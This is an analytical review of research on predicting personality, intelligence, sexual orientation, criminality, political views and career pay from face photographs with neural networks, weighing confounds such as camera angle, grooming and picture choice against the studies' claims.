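None of the margins of error includes zero, so the photographs almost certainly contained some information about every trait. The average correlation was 0.243, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance, and the best result, for men's conscientiousness, accounts for 13 per cent. Allowing for random error in the questionnaire raises these figures only slightly. Kachur and colleagues say that the method can hardly replace personality tests.

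The results only partly agree with those from Shanghai. Conscientiousness was the best-predicted trait for men in both studies. But Hu and colleagues could predict only extraversion in women, while the Russian network predicted all five traits and did better for women than for men on extraversion and neuroticism. A model trained on 400 people may have too little data to learn a weak relation. The Russian photographs also showed skin, hair and lighting, which the scans left out.

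The network gave fairly consistent scores to different photographs of the same person. Differences between people accounted for 79 to 88 per cent of the variation in its scores, and differences between photographs of the same person accounted for the rest. This kind of reliability does not show that the scores are correct. Someone who uploads three pictures taken in the same room with the same phone may get similar scores partly because of the room and the phone.

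### Does the network measure five traits?

In the supplement to their paper, Kachur and colleagues found that predicted agreeableness correlated less strongly with tested agreeableness (0.21 in men and 0.24 in women) than with tested conscientiousness (0.27 and 0.28). The predicted agreeableness score was therefore a slightly better guide to how orderly people said they were than to how kind they said they were.

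Openness has the same problem. In men, tested openness correlated more strongly with predicted conscientiousness (-0.22) than with predicted openness (0.19). The predicted traits also correlated more strongly with each other than the test scores did. Among women, the correlation between conscientiousness and neuroticism was -0.77 for the predictions and -0.50 for the test scores.

The network seems to have detected something broader than five separate traits, perhaps a general difference between people who describe themselves favourably and people who don't. Kachur and colleagues mention a general factor of personality and consistent differences in picture quality as possible explanations. In either case, the five scores for a face contain fewer than five independent pieces of information.

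### Comparisons with human judges

Kachur and colleagues claim that their network outperforms an average person who meets someone for the first time. They base this on a review of other studies, in which correlations between strangers' ratings and self-reports ranged from -0.01 to 0.29, depending on the trait. The network's average correlation of 0.243 is near the top of that range, and only its results for conscientiousness exceed it. Nobody rated the Russian photographs, so the network was not compared directly with people. It also had the advantage of learning from 11,202 completed questionnaires.

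*What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality* (2017) found that algorithms did better than human judges at sorting people by their self-reported traits from their profile pictures. As in the IQ study that used Facebook pictures, the algorithms saw the whole image, so they could use the choice of picture as well as the face.

People who know someone well judge their personality more accurately than strangers do. In the same review, ratings by relatives and colleagues correlated with self-reports at 0.30 to 0.49. Guenzel and colleagues describe the network's accuracy as similar to that of peers such as co-workers, for whom they give correlations of 0.30 to 0.41. This is true for conscientiousness, but the network's correlations for the other four traits are below 0.30 in both sexes.

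### Who made the model, and who can check it

Three of the five authors, including Kachur, worked for the company that supplied the data. Their affiliations included BestFitMe, which Biometric Update's *AI researchers say personality judgments can be made based on photographs* describes as a Russian-British start-up. The paper declares this interest and recommends commercial uses, such as suggesting products to customers and matching people for business negotiations. A commercial interest does not make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want independent confirmation.

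The researchers cannot release the photographs because they did not ask participants for permission to publish them. They did release the predicted and tested scores of the 1,245 held-out people in a public data set called *Face Shape and Personality*, which anyone can use to check the correlations. Without the photographs, outsiders cannot retrain the network or find out which parts of the pictures it relied on.

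The sample is also narrow. The participants were Russian-speaking, mostly white, and willing to trade photographs for a personality report, so the correlations could be higher or lower in other populations.

### Since 2020

The developers have since built a larger version. According to Guenzel and colleagues, who used it on photographs of some 96,000 business graduates, it draws on data from 128,453 people, about ten times as many as before. More data usually helps a network learn a weak signal, so this version may well be more accurate. But the accuracy figures that Guenzel and colleagues cite, correlations of 0.14 to 0.36, come from the 2020 test of the smaller model. No independent group appears to have repeated the original study with its own photographs and questionnaires.

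A shortage of suitable data is probably one reason, and better networks cannot make up for it. *Deep Personality Trait Recognition* (Zhao, Tang and Zhang, 2022) describes eight data sets used to train programs to recognise personality. Only two include participants' own questionnaire scores, and they cover 18 and 147 people. The others rely on observers' impressions or record emotions. Much recent work still predicts observers' impressions. *Joint Modeling of Big Five and HEXACO for Multimodal Apparent Personality-trait Recognition* (2025), for example, combines video, sound and text to predict perceived traits, using both the Big Five and a rival set of six.

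General-purpose AI models might get round the shortage. A user can show a face to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and ask for Big Five scores without collecting any training data. Language models predict personality moderately well from writing. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted people's questionnaire scores from their Facebook posts with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33, and another that found about 0.25 to 0.40 for written text. These figures are somewhat higher than the 0.24 that Kachur and colleagues reached with faces, and the GPT models in the Facebook study had no examples to learn from.

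Success with text may not carry over to photographs. People write about what they do, like and worry about, which is close to what personality questionnaires cover. A general model probably learns about faces largely from captions and comments, which record how people look to others. Such a model could agree closely with human raters and still predict questionnaire scores poorly. A convincing test would have to compare its answers with questionnaire scores, using photographs of people it could not recognise.

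*Do Social Judgements Made From Facial Photographs Predict Those Made In-Person?* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well human judgements of photographs match judgements made in person, using speed-dating sessions with nearly 700 students at the University of Queensland. The students talked in pairs for three minutes and then rated each other on eleven traits. A separate group rated the same students from passport-style photographs alone. The photograph ratings explained 11 per cent of the variance in how attractive the students seemed in person and 9 per cent in how athletic they seemed. For extraversion, they explained 3 per cent in women and had no significant relation to in-person ratings in men. Ratings of how organised, kind or anxious people seemed, which are close to conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, showed no significant relation in either sex.

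These percentages are low partly because each in-person rating came from a single conversation partner, whose quirks add noise. The researchers did not compare either set of ratings with a personality test, so the study measures agreement between impressions, not their accuracy. Still, if strangers could read personality well from a face, the two groups should have agreed more. The result is weaker evidence about neural networks, which might use cues that people overlook.

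## Does the signal come from the face or from the photograph?

When a program predicts a test score from a photograph better than chance, something in the photograph must be related to the score. It might be the shape of the face, or it might be the height of the camera, a pair of glasses or the choice of a smiling picture over a serious one. The correlation could be the same in each case, but the source affects whether the prediction will still work when someone else takes the picture and whether the person photographed can change it.

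### How could a face be related to a mind?

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, group the proposed mechanisms by whether the face affects the mind, the mind affects the face, or a common cause affects both.

Genes are the most obvious possible common cause of facial features and psychological traits. Kosinski and colleagues cite twin studies in which genes accounted for more than half of the variation in both facial features and political orientation. This shows that both are heritable, but not that the same genes influence both. Eye colour and blood group, for example, are both inherited, but you can't work out one from the other.

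In *Shared heritability of human face and brain shape* (2021), Naqvi, Sleyp and colleagues looked for genetic variants linked to the shape of both the face and the brain. They used brain scans and genetic data from 19,644 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They found 472 places in the genome where variants were associated with brain shape, and 76 of these were also linked to face shape. This overlap is biologically plausible because the face and the front of the brain form side by side in the embryo, push against each other as they grow and exchange chemical signals.

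Naqvi and colleagues then divided the whole genome into blocks and checked whether the blocks most strongly associated with one trait were also most strongly associated with another. Brain shape shared genetic influences with intelligence, neuroticism and every other behavioural or cognitive trait they examined. Face shape had no detectable overlap with any of those traits. They suggest that face and brain influence each other early in development, while the later folding of the brain's surface matters more for cognition. They add that larger studies could still find an overlap. They also studied only shape, so their result doesn't cover genes that might affect both skin and intelligence. Still, it fits Lee and colleagues' finding that face shape explained only about 2 per cent of the variance in IQ.

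Hormones before birth are another possible explanation. In the best-known version of the theory, unusual exposure to male hormones in the womb affects both the shape of the face and later sexual orientation. Andrews and colleagues reply that, in twin research, 52 per cent of the identical twin brothers of gay men were also gay, compared with 22 per cent of non-identical twin brothers and 11 per cent of genetically unrelated brothers. They conclude that hormones in the womb cannot be the only cause. However, hormones could still affect the face if they were only a partial cause, so the figures rule out only the strongest form of the theory.

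A face could also influence its owner through how other people treat them. If strangers treat a man with a large jaw as dominant, he may gradually become so. Faces also affect prison sentences, careers and income, and Kosinski and colleagues note that growing richer tends to make people more conservative. For intelligence, the existing data count against this mechanism. Raters think attractive people are more intelligent, so if being taken for clever raised IQ, attractive people should score higher, but Lee and colleagues found almost no relation between attractiveness and IQ. Political views and personality may depend more on how others treat a person, though the evidence for that is indirect.

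Finally, habits can change a face. Smiling leaves wrinkles, smoking and sunlight damage the skin, and diet alters facial fat. Kosinski and colleagues call this the Dorian Gray effect, after the Oscar Wilde character whose portrait records his sins. In *In your face*, Peterson, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) propose a link that doesn't take years to develop. They treat the readiness to show emotion as a stable trait and argue that it may reliably signal political orientation.

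If habits gradually shaped the face over decades, predictions should be better for older people. The available data show no such trend. When Kosinski and colleagues applied a model to politicians born between 1900 and 1994, the correlations for five successive birth groups were 0.10, 0.18, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.15. This is a weak test, though, because the model was trained on students with a median age of 22 and so had little opportunity to learn how faces change over decades.

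### What else does a photograph record?

The simplest rival explanation is that a model detects age and sex. In the student sample of Kosinski and colleagues, a model given only age, sex and ethnicity predicted political orientation at 0.23. Nearly all of this came from sex, as the women were more liberal. A face model could therefore have reached a similar figure just by distinguishing men from women.

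Ethnicity can have the same effect. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, trained a network on portraits of candidates in Danish local elections. They first removed 118 people who did not appear to be of European origin, because they were 2.5 times as common on the left as on the right. Without that step, the network could have scored well by recognising ethnicity. Class is harder to remove because it shows in clothes, grooming and picture quality, and few studies record participants' income.

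Rasmussen and colleagues had cropped each portrait to a square around the face and converted it to black and white, since red and blue stand for left and right in Danish politics. They then made heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence a network's output. The highlighted areas were on the face for women but included the shirt collar for men. When the researchers cropped the men's pictures again to show only the face, accuracy fell from 65 to 61 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Removing the collars and background therefore eliminated more than a quarter of the network's advantage over guessing.

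The remaining 61 per cent did not necessarily come from anatomy either. The candidates whom the network judged right-wing smiled more (its predictions correlated with a measure of happy expression at 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women), but Kosinski and colleagues cite research in which liberals smiled more intensely and genuinely. How much candidates smile in election portraits seems to depend on what they think will win votes, which may differ between parties and countries.

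People also choose which picture to show. Liu, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, in *Analyzing Personality through Social Media Profile Picture Choice* (2016), studied the profile pictures of 66,502 Twitter users. Too few had taken a personality test, so the researchers estimated each user's Big Five scores from the wording of their tweets, using a model trained on about 70,000 Facebook users who had taken one. They measured features of the pictures such as colour, sharpness, composition, glasses, the number of faces and the emotions shown. After controlling for age and sex, they found that agreeable and conscientious users showed more positive emotion in their pictures, and that users high in openness chose more aesthetically pleasing photographs.

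The estimated traits are a rough substitute for test scores. For 254 users who had also filled in a questionnaire, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.15 to 0.22 for the same trait. Liu and colleagues may therefore have found, in part, a relation between how people present themselves online in words and how they do so in pictures. Even so, their result suggests how a network could learn something about conscientiousness from a photograph without measuring any feature of the face. Kachur and colleagues raise this possibility about the selfies in their own study.

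### Sexual orientation and dating photographs

The dispute over Wang and Kosinski's study of sexual orientation (2018) shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the face from those of the photograph when people have taken their own pictures. The study used about 35,000 photographs of white Americans from dating profiles and Facebook, and its model scored 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, makes clear that these scores are values of a measure called AUC, not the share of people the model classified correctly. An AUC of 81 per cent means that, given a randomly chosen gay man and a randomly chosen straight man, the model gives the gay man the higher score 81 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and human judges reached 61 per cent for men and 54 per cent for women.

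Wang and Kosinski tested another model that used only the positions of points on the face. The outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. They argued that grooming was unlikely to explain this, since the outline of a face is hard to alter, and took the result as support for the hormone theory.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that the outline of a face in a photograph depends on the camera angle. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. They also pointed to differences between gay and straight people in glasses, make-up and facial hair. In a survey of grooming and lifestyle, the answers to eight yes-or-no questions distinguished gay from straight women with an AUC of 0.70, almost exactly what the network achieved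 from a single photograph.

Leuner repeated the work with 20,910 new dating-website photographs of people from many countries and several ethnic groups. The network again did better than chance, with an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women from one picture. He then shrank each picture to a grid of five by five coloured squares, which left no recognisable features. A model trained on these grids reached 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, so brightness and colour alone gave most of the advantage over guessing. Brightness and colour might reflect skin, but they could equally reflect make-up, studio lighting, the type of phone or the way a website compresses its pictures.

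Leuner also tested the proposed confounds one at a time, with less conclusive results than his summary suggests. The network still worked when he balanced the groups so that gay and straight men wore glasses equally often. But 20 per cent of both groups already wore glasses, so glasses could not have helped the network much with men. Among women, 20 per cent of those who were gay and 4 per cent of those who were straight wore glasses, but there were too few straight women with glasses for a test. Balancing facial hair, which was more common among straight men, is a better control, and it left accuracy almost unchanged at 0.67.

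Leuner found no strong correlation between head angle and sexual orientation. The largest was 0.16, for men tilting their heads to one side. If the network's scores follow a bell curve in each group, its AUC of 0.68 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31, so head tilt could supply a noticeable part of the signal. Leuner did not test the three directions of tilt together.

Leuner also ran his models on photographs in which three people, including critics of the original study, had changed their glasses, make-up, beard or camera angle to look more stereotypically gay or straight. Every model gave both pictures of the same person the same label. He calculated that this would happen by chance once in 512 times, but his calculation assumes that the models assign labels at random. A model that responded to the lighting or background, which were similar in each pair, would also give both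 pictures the same label.

The comparison of facial parts is more informative. The facial outline predicted at least as well as any other part in the original study, but it was among the least predictive parts in Leuner's data, where the eyes were best. A hormonal effect on the jaw should appear in both samples. The samples differ in nationality, ethnicity and age, so the effect could still be specific to white Americans, but differences in how people on different websites take pictures explain the change at least as well.

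Wang and Kosinski trained a second network to tell men from women and found that gay men's faces scored as more feminine than straight men's. Andrews and colleagues also call this part of the argument circular, saying that the result follows automatically once a model can separate gay from straight faces. It doesn't follow, because two groups can differ in ways that have nothing to do with sex. A better objection is that the second network also scored pictures that people had chosen of themselves, so a shaved chin or shaped eyebrows could make a man's face score as more feminine.

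These studies show that dating photographs contain information about sexual orientation. They do not show how much of it, if any, comes from the shape of the face, and Leuner reaches the same conclusion.

### Criminality and identity photographs

Identity photographs seem to be a better basis for comparison because their format is fixed. *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) used fewer than 2,000 of them, all of Chinese men, some of whom had criminal convictions. The best of its four models, a neural network, classified 89.5 per cent of the photographs correctly. Wu and Zhang presented this as strong evidence that a face can reveal criminality, and said their method was free of human observers' biases.

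Andrews and colleagues examined the six photographs that the paper reproduces, three from each group. The convicted men are older, look unhappy and wear black T-shirts, while the others are younger, smile and wear white collars and jackets. Six pictures cannot establish that the whole collection followed this pattern, but they do show that a fixed format leaves room for differences in age, expression and dress. A network can detect any of these more easily than a difference in bone structure.

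Another objection in the same critique is that overfitting, or learning accidental features of the training data, is impossible to prevent with so few pictures. That overstates the problem, because testing a model on people it has not seen exposes overfitting. But such a test does not detect confounds. If convicted men look unhappier in the training pictures, they will also look unhappier in test pictures from the same collection, and a model that relies on expression will pass.

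A classifier can score higher when each group's pictures come from a different source. Kabir and colleagues (2020) reported an accuracy of 89.5 per cent in sorting faces into "normal", drug-addicted, autistic and criminal. They gathered the pictures from the web and did not explain how they assigned the labels. Andrews and colleagues think the labels were very likely search terms. An image search for criminals returns mostly police mugshots, so a network can pick out the criminals by learning what a mugshot looks like. The printed examples of autistic people all appeared to show people with chromosomal disorders such as Down syndrome, which is a different condition. Any study that takes one group's identity photographs from the police and the other's from elsewhere runs a similar risk.

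Conviction is also a problematic label, because it records what the police and courts did as well as what the person did. Poor people are more likely to face arrest and conviction, and poverty shows in clothing and grooming. Even a perfect predictor of convictions would partly predict whom the police arrest. IQ scores have less of this problem because the examiner counts correct answers.

### Political orientation without make-up, beards or jewellery

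Researchers have tried hardest to remove the photograph's influence in studies of political orientation. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) tested a face-recognition algorithm on pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and dating websites. Shown one liberal and one conservative, the algorithm identified which was which 72 per cent of the time, or 69 per cent when the two were matched on age, sex and ethnicity. People were right 55 per cent of the time. Because these were profile pictures, it was again unclear whether the signal came from the face or from the photograph.

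Kosinski and colleagues then studied 591 people, mostly students, whom they had photographed at a private American university. The participants wore black T-shirts and removed their jewellery, and the men shaved. All participants wiped their faces until a fresh wipe came away clean, and held their hair back with a headband. They sat upright in front of a plain background, with the camera level with their eyes, breathed out slowly and relaxed their faces. An assistant who did not know the purpose of the study chose the best picture of each person.

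Like Keles and colleagues, the researchers used a face-recognition network and a regression, here to predict each person's score on a five-question scale from conservative to liberal. They first removed the differences in scores that age, sex and ethnicity could predict. They tested the model on each person after training it on all the others. Its predictions correlated with the remaining differences at 0.22 (margin of error 0.15 to 0.30). Further checks found no relation with skin colour, eye colour or traces of emotion, and the network made almost no use of hair or background.

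This rules out most of the confounds in the other two disputes. It also suggests that presentation adds to the signal in ordinary profile pictures, where judging 69 per cent of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, compared with 0.22 here. The gap cannot be attributed to presentation alone, however, because the model in the larger study learned from more than a thousand times as many people. Kosinski told Dolan (2024), in *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces*, that much of the signal in profile pictures probably comes from choices made by the person in the photo.

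The angle of the head remains a problem. Among the features the researchers measured, only the size of the lower face was clearly related to politics, and liberals had smaller lower faces on average (a correlation of magnitude 0.14). Andrews and colleagues argue that tilting the head forward produces the same appearance, making the forehead look larger and the chin smaller and shifting the nose and lips down. They doubt that a student told to hold the chin at 90 degrees to the body will do so precisely. They suggest a bite bar, which participants grip with their teeth to keep the head still.

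Kosinski and colleagues admit that head position may have played some role, but they consider a large one unlikely because head position correlated with political orientation at only 0.10 in the earlier study of profile pictures. A correlation of 0.10 would still matter when the whole signal is 0.22. The researchers also averaged the network's numbers for each picture with those for its mirror image. This helps if someone turns or leans to one side, because the mirror image turns or leans the other way. It doesn't help if the head tips forward or back, which is the movement the critics have in mind, because the mirror image tips in the same direction.

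The sample was also heavily liberal, with 341 Democrats and 49 Republicans among the 589 who stated an affiliation, so the model mostly learned to separate more liberal students from less liberal ones. The researchers adjusted for ethnicity only as white or non-white. Results were almost the same among white participants alone, but that category covers many ancestries. They did not adjust for family income, which they list as a possible common cause.

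They also tested the model on official portraits of 3,401 politicians. Its predictions correlated with party at 0.13, ranging from 0.08 in Britain to 0.15 in the United States and Canada. The model was trained on expressionless students, so even a small correlation among smiling politicians is good evidence that it learned more than the quirks of one photo session. It is weaker evidence about voters' faces, because parties and electorates select politicians partly for their looks.

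The paper also reports that human raters matched the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21. That figure depends on choosing the highest of fifteen results, which varied with how many ratings the researchers averaged per face. With one rating, the correlation was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. It rose to 0.21 with eleven ratings, then fell to 0.16 with twelve and 0.02 with thirteen. Few faces had that many ratings, and the 0.21 is based on 145 faces, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.36. The raters probably did detect something, but 0.21 is likely to be too high.

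In this study, political orientation is more likely than not related to the face itself, though posture or family background may explain part of the 0.22 correlation. Kosinski told Dolan that the results should be considered tentative until independent researchers have replicated them.

### Is prediction without a known cause pseudoscience?

Andrews and colleagues call this line of research pseudoscience. They accept that the models are accurate on new pictures from the same collection, and that the data therefore contain real patterns. They object to inferring the cause of those patterns from the models' accuracy. Any natural data set contains regularities, some from the world and some from the way the researchers collected and labelled the data, and each could have many different causes. We would expect high accuracy if hormones shaped gay men's jaws, and also if gay men held their phones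 at a different height, so accuracy cannot favour one explanation over the other.

This criticism of the claims about hormones and criminality is right. Journal editors seem to have partly agreed. According to Andrews and colleagues, Wang and Kosinski wrote in their preprint that the results gave "strong support" to the hormone theory, but editorial intervention changed this to "consistent with" the theory in the published version.

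The usual reply is that a prediction can be useful without a known cause. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but a sailor who sees it fall is right to head for port. Kosinski and colleagues take a similar view of faces. They do not claim to know the mechanism, and they argue that even a moderately accurate algorithm can have large effects when applied to a whole population, for instance to choose which political advertisement each person sees.

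Whether the source of the signal matters depends on whether conditions stay the same. Suppose a newspaper wants to guess the politics of male candidates from their portraits in the next Danish local election. If the broadcaster collects the pictures as before and the candidates dress as before, a network that relies on shirt collars will do about as well as last time, and the newspaper doesn't need to know why. But if the broadcaster photographs every candidate in the same T-shirt, or the newspaper applies the network to men in a country where the left wears ties, accuracy may drop to chance because collars no longer indicate politics in the same way. A network that relied on jaw shape would still work with the new clothes, and it might work in the other country if jaws and politics were related in the same way there.

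Models can lose accuracy when conditions change. When Rasmussen and colleagues moved from local candidates to members of the Danish parliament, accuracy fell from 61 to 57 per cent for men but stayed at 61 for women. A change in the photographs can be harder to notice. If a dating website starts to compress its pictures differently, a model that relies on fine texture may score the same faces differently. Anyone who uses a predictor without knowing why it works therefore has to keep checking it against new test scores, which is expensive and removes much of the reason for using photographs.

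Andrews and colleagues also make the stronger claim that acting on a model's output means accepting a causal interpretation of it. The sailor is a counterexample, since one can act on a barometer without any theory of what it does. The claim is correct when someone tries to change an outcome by changing its sign. A person who forces the needle up to prevent the storm has mistaken a sign for a cause, and so has an organisation that advises people to change their faces to become more conscientious. The claim also holds when the label is suspect. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a bank whose past refusals of Black applicants train a model to recommend more refusals. If the bank follows the model, it treats the applicants as unlikely to repay, when the data may only reflect its own past decisions.

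They go too far in saying that only evidence about biological mechanisms could settle the matter. Researchers would need that evidence to show why faces and traits are related, but they need better photographs to find out whether the signal is in the face at all.

### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could recruit several thousand people in two or more countries, give them an IQ test and a personality questionnaire, and record their parents' income and education. They would scan each face in three dimensions, as Hu and colleagues did in Shanghai, without make-up or facial hair. Software can turn the scans into front-facing pictures with the same lighting and head angle, which deals with the objection about tilt better than a bite bar does. The researchers would randomly assign participants to rooms, scanners and operators, so that no trait could be linked to particular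 equipment. Each participant would also supply a picture they had chosen themselves.

The researchers would then train one model on the chosen pictures and another on the standardised ones, and test both models on both kinds of picture, using people from a country that contributed no training data. If the signal is in the face, the model trained on chosen pictures should keep most of its accuracy on the standardised ones. If it comes from the photograph, accuracy should fall to about what a model could achieve from age, sex and ancestry alone. With 2,500 people in the test group, the margin of error would be about ±0.04, small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.1.

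Including pairs of siblings would remove much of the influence of family background. Brothers grow up with the same parents, income and ancestry, so if the brother whose face gets the higher predicted score also tends to score higher on the test, class cannot be the explanation. Kosinski and colleagues carried out part of this design by training on standardised pictures and testing on politicians' portraits. Nobody appears to have done even this part for IQ.

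## Do personality scores taken from faces predict people's careers?

A personality score taken from a photograph could be useful to an employer if it predicted how people's careers turned out, even if nobody knew exactly what it measured. Guenzel and three other economists tested whether such scores predict the careers of business graduates. They ran the updated version of Kachur and colleagues' network on LinkedIn profile pictures, called the resulting scores the "Photo Big 5", and compared them with the graduates' schools, jobs and pay. They released a draft in 2025 and a revised version in 2026.

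A personality score taken from a face could predict an outcome such as pay without measuring personality. The score may go with higher pay because it reflects a person's character, or because employers favour people who look a certain way, and the pay figures would look the same in both cases.

### The graduates and their estimated pay

The researchers began with 235,930 people who had finished a full-time MBA at one of the 110 highest-ranked American schools between 2000 and 2023 and started a job in the year they graduated or the next. Of these, 146,326 had a profile picture, and the software could score 109,555 of the pictures. The researchers then kept only the 96,909 people whose first job was in the United States (70,593 men and 26,316 women).

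LinkedIn profiles list jobs but not salaries. The workforce-data company Revelio Labs estimated each person's pay from their job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, using sources such as visa applications and job advertisements. Two people who match on all of these get the same estimate, even if one negotiated a bigger bonus. A score that "predicts pay" in this study therefore predicts what kind of job someone holds.

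Many of the photographs must also have been taken after the men started the first job whose pay the photographs are supposed to predict. The men finished their degrees at 30 on average, and software that estimates age from faces put them at 34 in the pictures. Someone with a well-paid job may be more likely to have a professional portrait.

### How large are the differences in pay?

Guenzel and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each sex, weighting each of the five scores by how it related to first pay. Applying these weights to a person's scores gives the pay predicted from their face alone. The researchers ranked people by predicted pay and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. They describe the top fifth as having "desirable" personalities, meaning only that their scores went with higher pay in this sample.

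The table shows how much higher the top fifth's estimated first pay was as the researchers added controls, each row keeping those above it.

| Controls | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Attractiveness and features of the photograph | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |

An algorithm rated attractiveness. The photograph features were sharpness, lighting, glasses, facial expression, apparent age and the probability that someone had edited the image. Controlling for attractiveness and these features together cut the men's gap by more than half, so much of what the scores captured overlapped with looks and presentation. Because the researchers added them all in one step, the table does not separate the effect of attractiveness from that of, say, apparent age.

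The remaining gap of 4 to 5 per cent is about what a graduate would gain from a school ranked ten places higher. But first pay varies far more than that, with the middle half of the men earning between $89,000 and $179,000. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the five scores explain about 0.3 per cent of the variance in men's first pay and 0.6 per cent in women's, controlling only for graduation year. A randomly chosen man from the top fifth has higher pay than a randomly chosen man from the bottom fifth about 54 per cent of the time. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of the variation remains unexplained, and point out that the same is true of school rank and test scores, which employers use anyway.

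Some of the researchers' comparisons exaggerate how well the scores predict pay. They report that the men's gap of 4.3 per cent is much larger than the 1.4 per cent associated with attractiveness. But the 1.4 per cent is for a difference of one standard deviation, while the averages of the top and bottom fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. On the same scale, attractiveness is associated with a gap of about 3.9 per cent for men, nearly as much as all five personality scores together. For women the figure is about 2 per cent, so the scores do predict women's pay better than attractiveness does. The comparison with race has a similar problem. The gap between Black and white graduates was 3.5 per cent for men and 7.3 per cent for women, but those figures compare the averages of whole groups, whereas the researchers built the "desirable" groups to be as far apart in pay as the scores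 allow.

#### How much of the gap is chance?

The regression weights are fitted to the pay data, so even five meaningless scores would produce a gap between the top and bottom fifths. Judging from the paper's margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1 per cent in first pay for men and 2 per cent for women. The observed gaps are clearly larger, so the relation with first pay is real, though the gaps slightly exaggerate it.

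The evidence for pay growth is weaker. Between the first job and the fifth year, pay rose 2.2 per cent more for men in the top fifth than for men in the bottom fifth. The gap for women was 2.4 per cent. In samples of this size, chance alone would produce gaps of about 1.6 per cent for men and 2.5 per cent for women. Higher conscientiousness scores also went with faster growth for men but slower growth for women, which is easier to explain as noise than as a real psychological difference.

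Personality scores taken from faces are more firmly related to other outcomes. With full controls, people whose scores were in the top fifth for "desirability" in school rank had attended schools ranked 2.6 places higher for men and 6.6 for women. High extraversion scores were associated with lower-ranked schools but higher pay, so the "desirable" personality for admission differs from the one for salary.

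The largest effect was on how long people stayed in their first job, which averaged a little over four years. The gap was about 0.9 years for men and 1.5 for women. This result does not depend on estimated salaries but does require people to keep their profiles up to date. Someone who stops updating their profile appears never to leave their job and also keeps an old photograph, and either could affect the result. Controlling for apparent age and image sharpness partly addresses this.

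### Two photographs, grades and test scores

Guenzel and colleagues also obtained records for 1,374 students from several top MBA programmes. For 273 of them, they had both a LinkedIn picture and a student directory picture taken about eight years earlier on average. When they plotted the LinkedIn scores against the directory scores, the slopes of the fitted lines ranged from 0.57 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. A slope of 0.69 means that someone who scored 0.10 above average in the directory picture tended to score about 0.07 above average in the LinkedIn picture. The scores were fairly consistent, given that many of the directory pictures were black and white.

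They also report slopes of 0.93 to 0.96 for lines forced through zero, but these slopes are not evidence that the scores are related. All the scores cluster around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two unrelated sets of such scores would also give a slope of about 0.95.

The consistent part of the score may reflect a person's bone structure, ancestry or attractiveness rather than personality, since these also stay much the same over eight years.

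The scores correlated only weakly with grades and with results on the GMAT, the usual admission test for business schools. The correlations averaged 0.06 in absolute value for men and 0.09 for women. The strongest, -0.30, was between women's extraversion scores and the mathematical part of the test. The researchers conclude that the Photo Big 5 adds information that grades and tests do not contain. That follows if the scores predict careers, but scores that were mostly noise would also correlate weakly with grades. Students at top schools also have similar test results, which lowers any correlation with those results.

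In this smaller sample, the pay gap was about 22 per cent for men and 16 per cent for women, and adding grades and GMAT results to the regression barely changed it. These gaps are several times larger than in the full sample, and the main reason is probably the small number of people, 883 men and 217 women. In a sample this size, chance alone would produce a gap of about 14 per cent for men and 15 to 20 per cent for women. The figures give little support for the claim that the scores predict pay just as well after accounting for academic ability.

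### Do the scores measure personality?

Nobody in the LinkedIn sample filled in a personality questionnaire, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* confirms. Treating the scores as measures of personality assumes that the network works on these graduates as it did on the Russian-speaking volunteers whose data trained it.

In slides presented in February 2025, Guenzel and colleagues checked the Photo Big 5 directly against survey scores for a smaller group from the top MBA programmes, 544 men and 380 women. They converted the survey's narrower traits into the Big Five and found an average correlation of 0.166 for men and 0.186 for women, or about 3 per cent of the variance. Kachur and colleagues had reported an average of 0.243 in their own sample. The March 2025 draft leaves out the survey comparison, although it is the most relevant evidence on whether the scores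 measure personality in the people being studied, and it suggests that they do so weakly.

The two papers' tables give another reason for caution. Among the men in Kachur and colleagues' study, questionnaire scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at 0.41, so men who described themselves as kind also tended to describe themselves as orderly. Among the male MBA graduates, the Photo Big 5 scores for the same two traits correlated at -0.30, so men whose faces scored high on one tended to score low on the other.

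The correlations between other pairs of traits also differ. Extraversion and openness correlated at about 0.25 in the Russian men's questionnaires and at 0.74 in the male graduates' photo scores. For women, conscientiousness and neuroticism correlated at -0.50 in the questionnaires and -0.23 in the photo scores. Guenzel and colleagues correctly note that both studies found meaningful correlations between traits, but they do not discuss the change of sign.

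The graduates are a selected group, and selection can reverse a correlation. Suppose business schools admit men who are either very kind or very organised. The less kind men they admit will tend to be organised, because otherwise they would not have got in, so the two traits could be negatively correlated among students even if they are positively correlated in everyone else. But schools select on character, which the photo scores track only weakly. With the accuracy that Kachur and colleagues reported, a swing from 0.41 to -0.30 in the correlation between the traits themselves would move the correlation between the photo scores by only about 0.05. Selection could explain more if schools chose students partly for their looks.

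The updated algorithm is a more likely cause. It was trained on about ten times as many people as the version Kachur and colleagues tested, and it may combine facial features differently.

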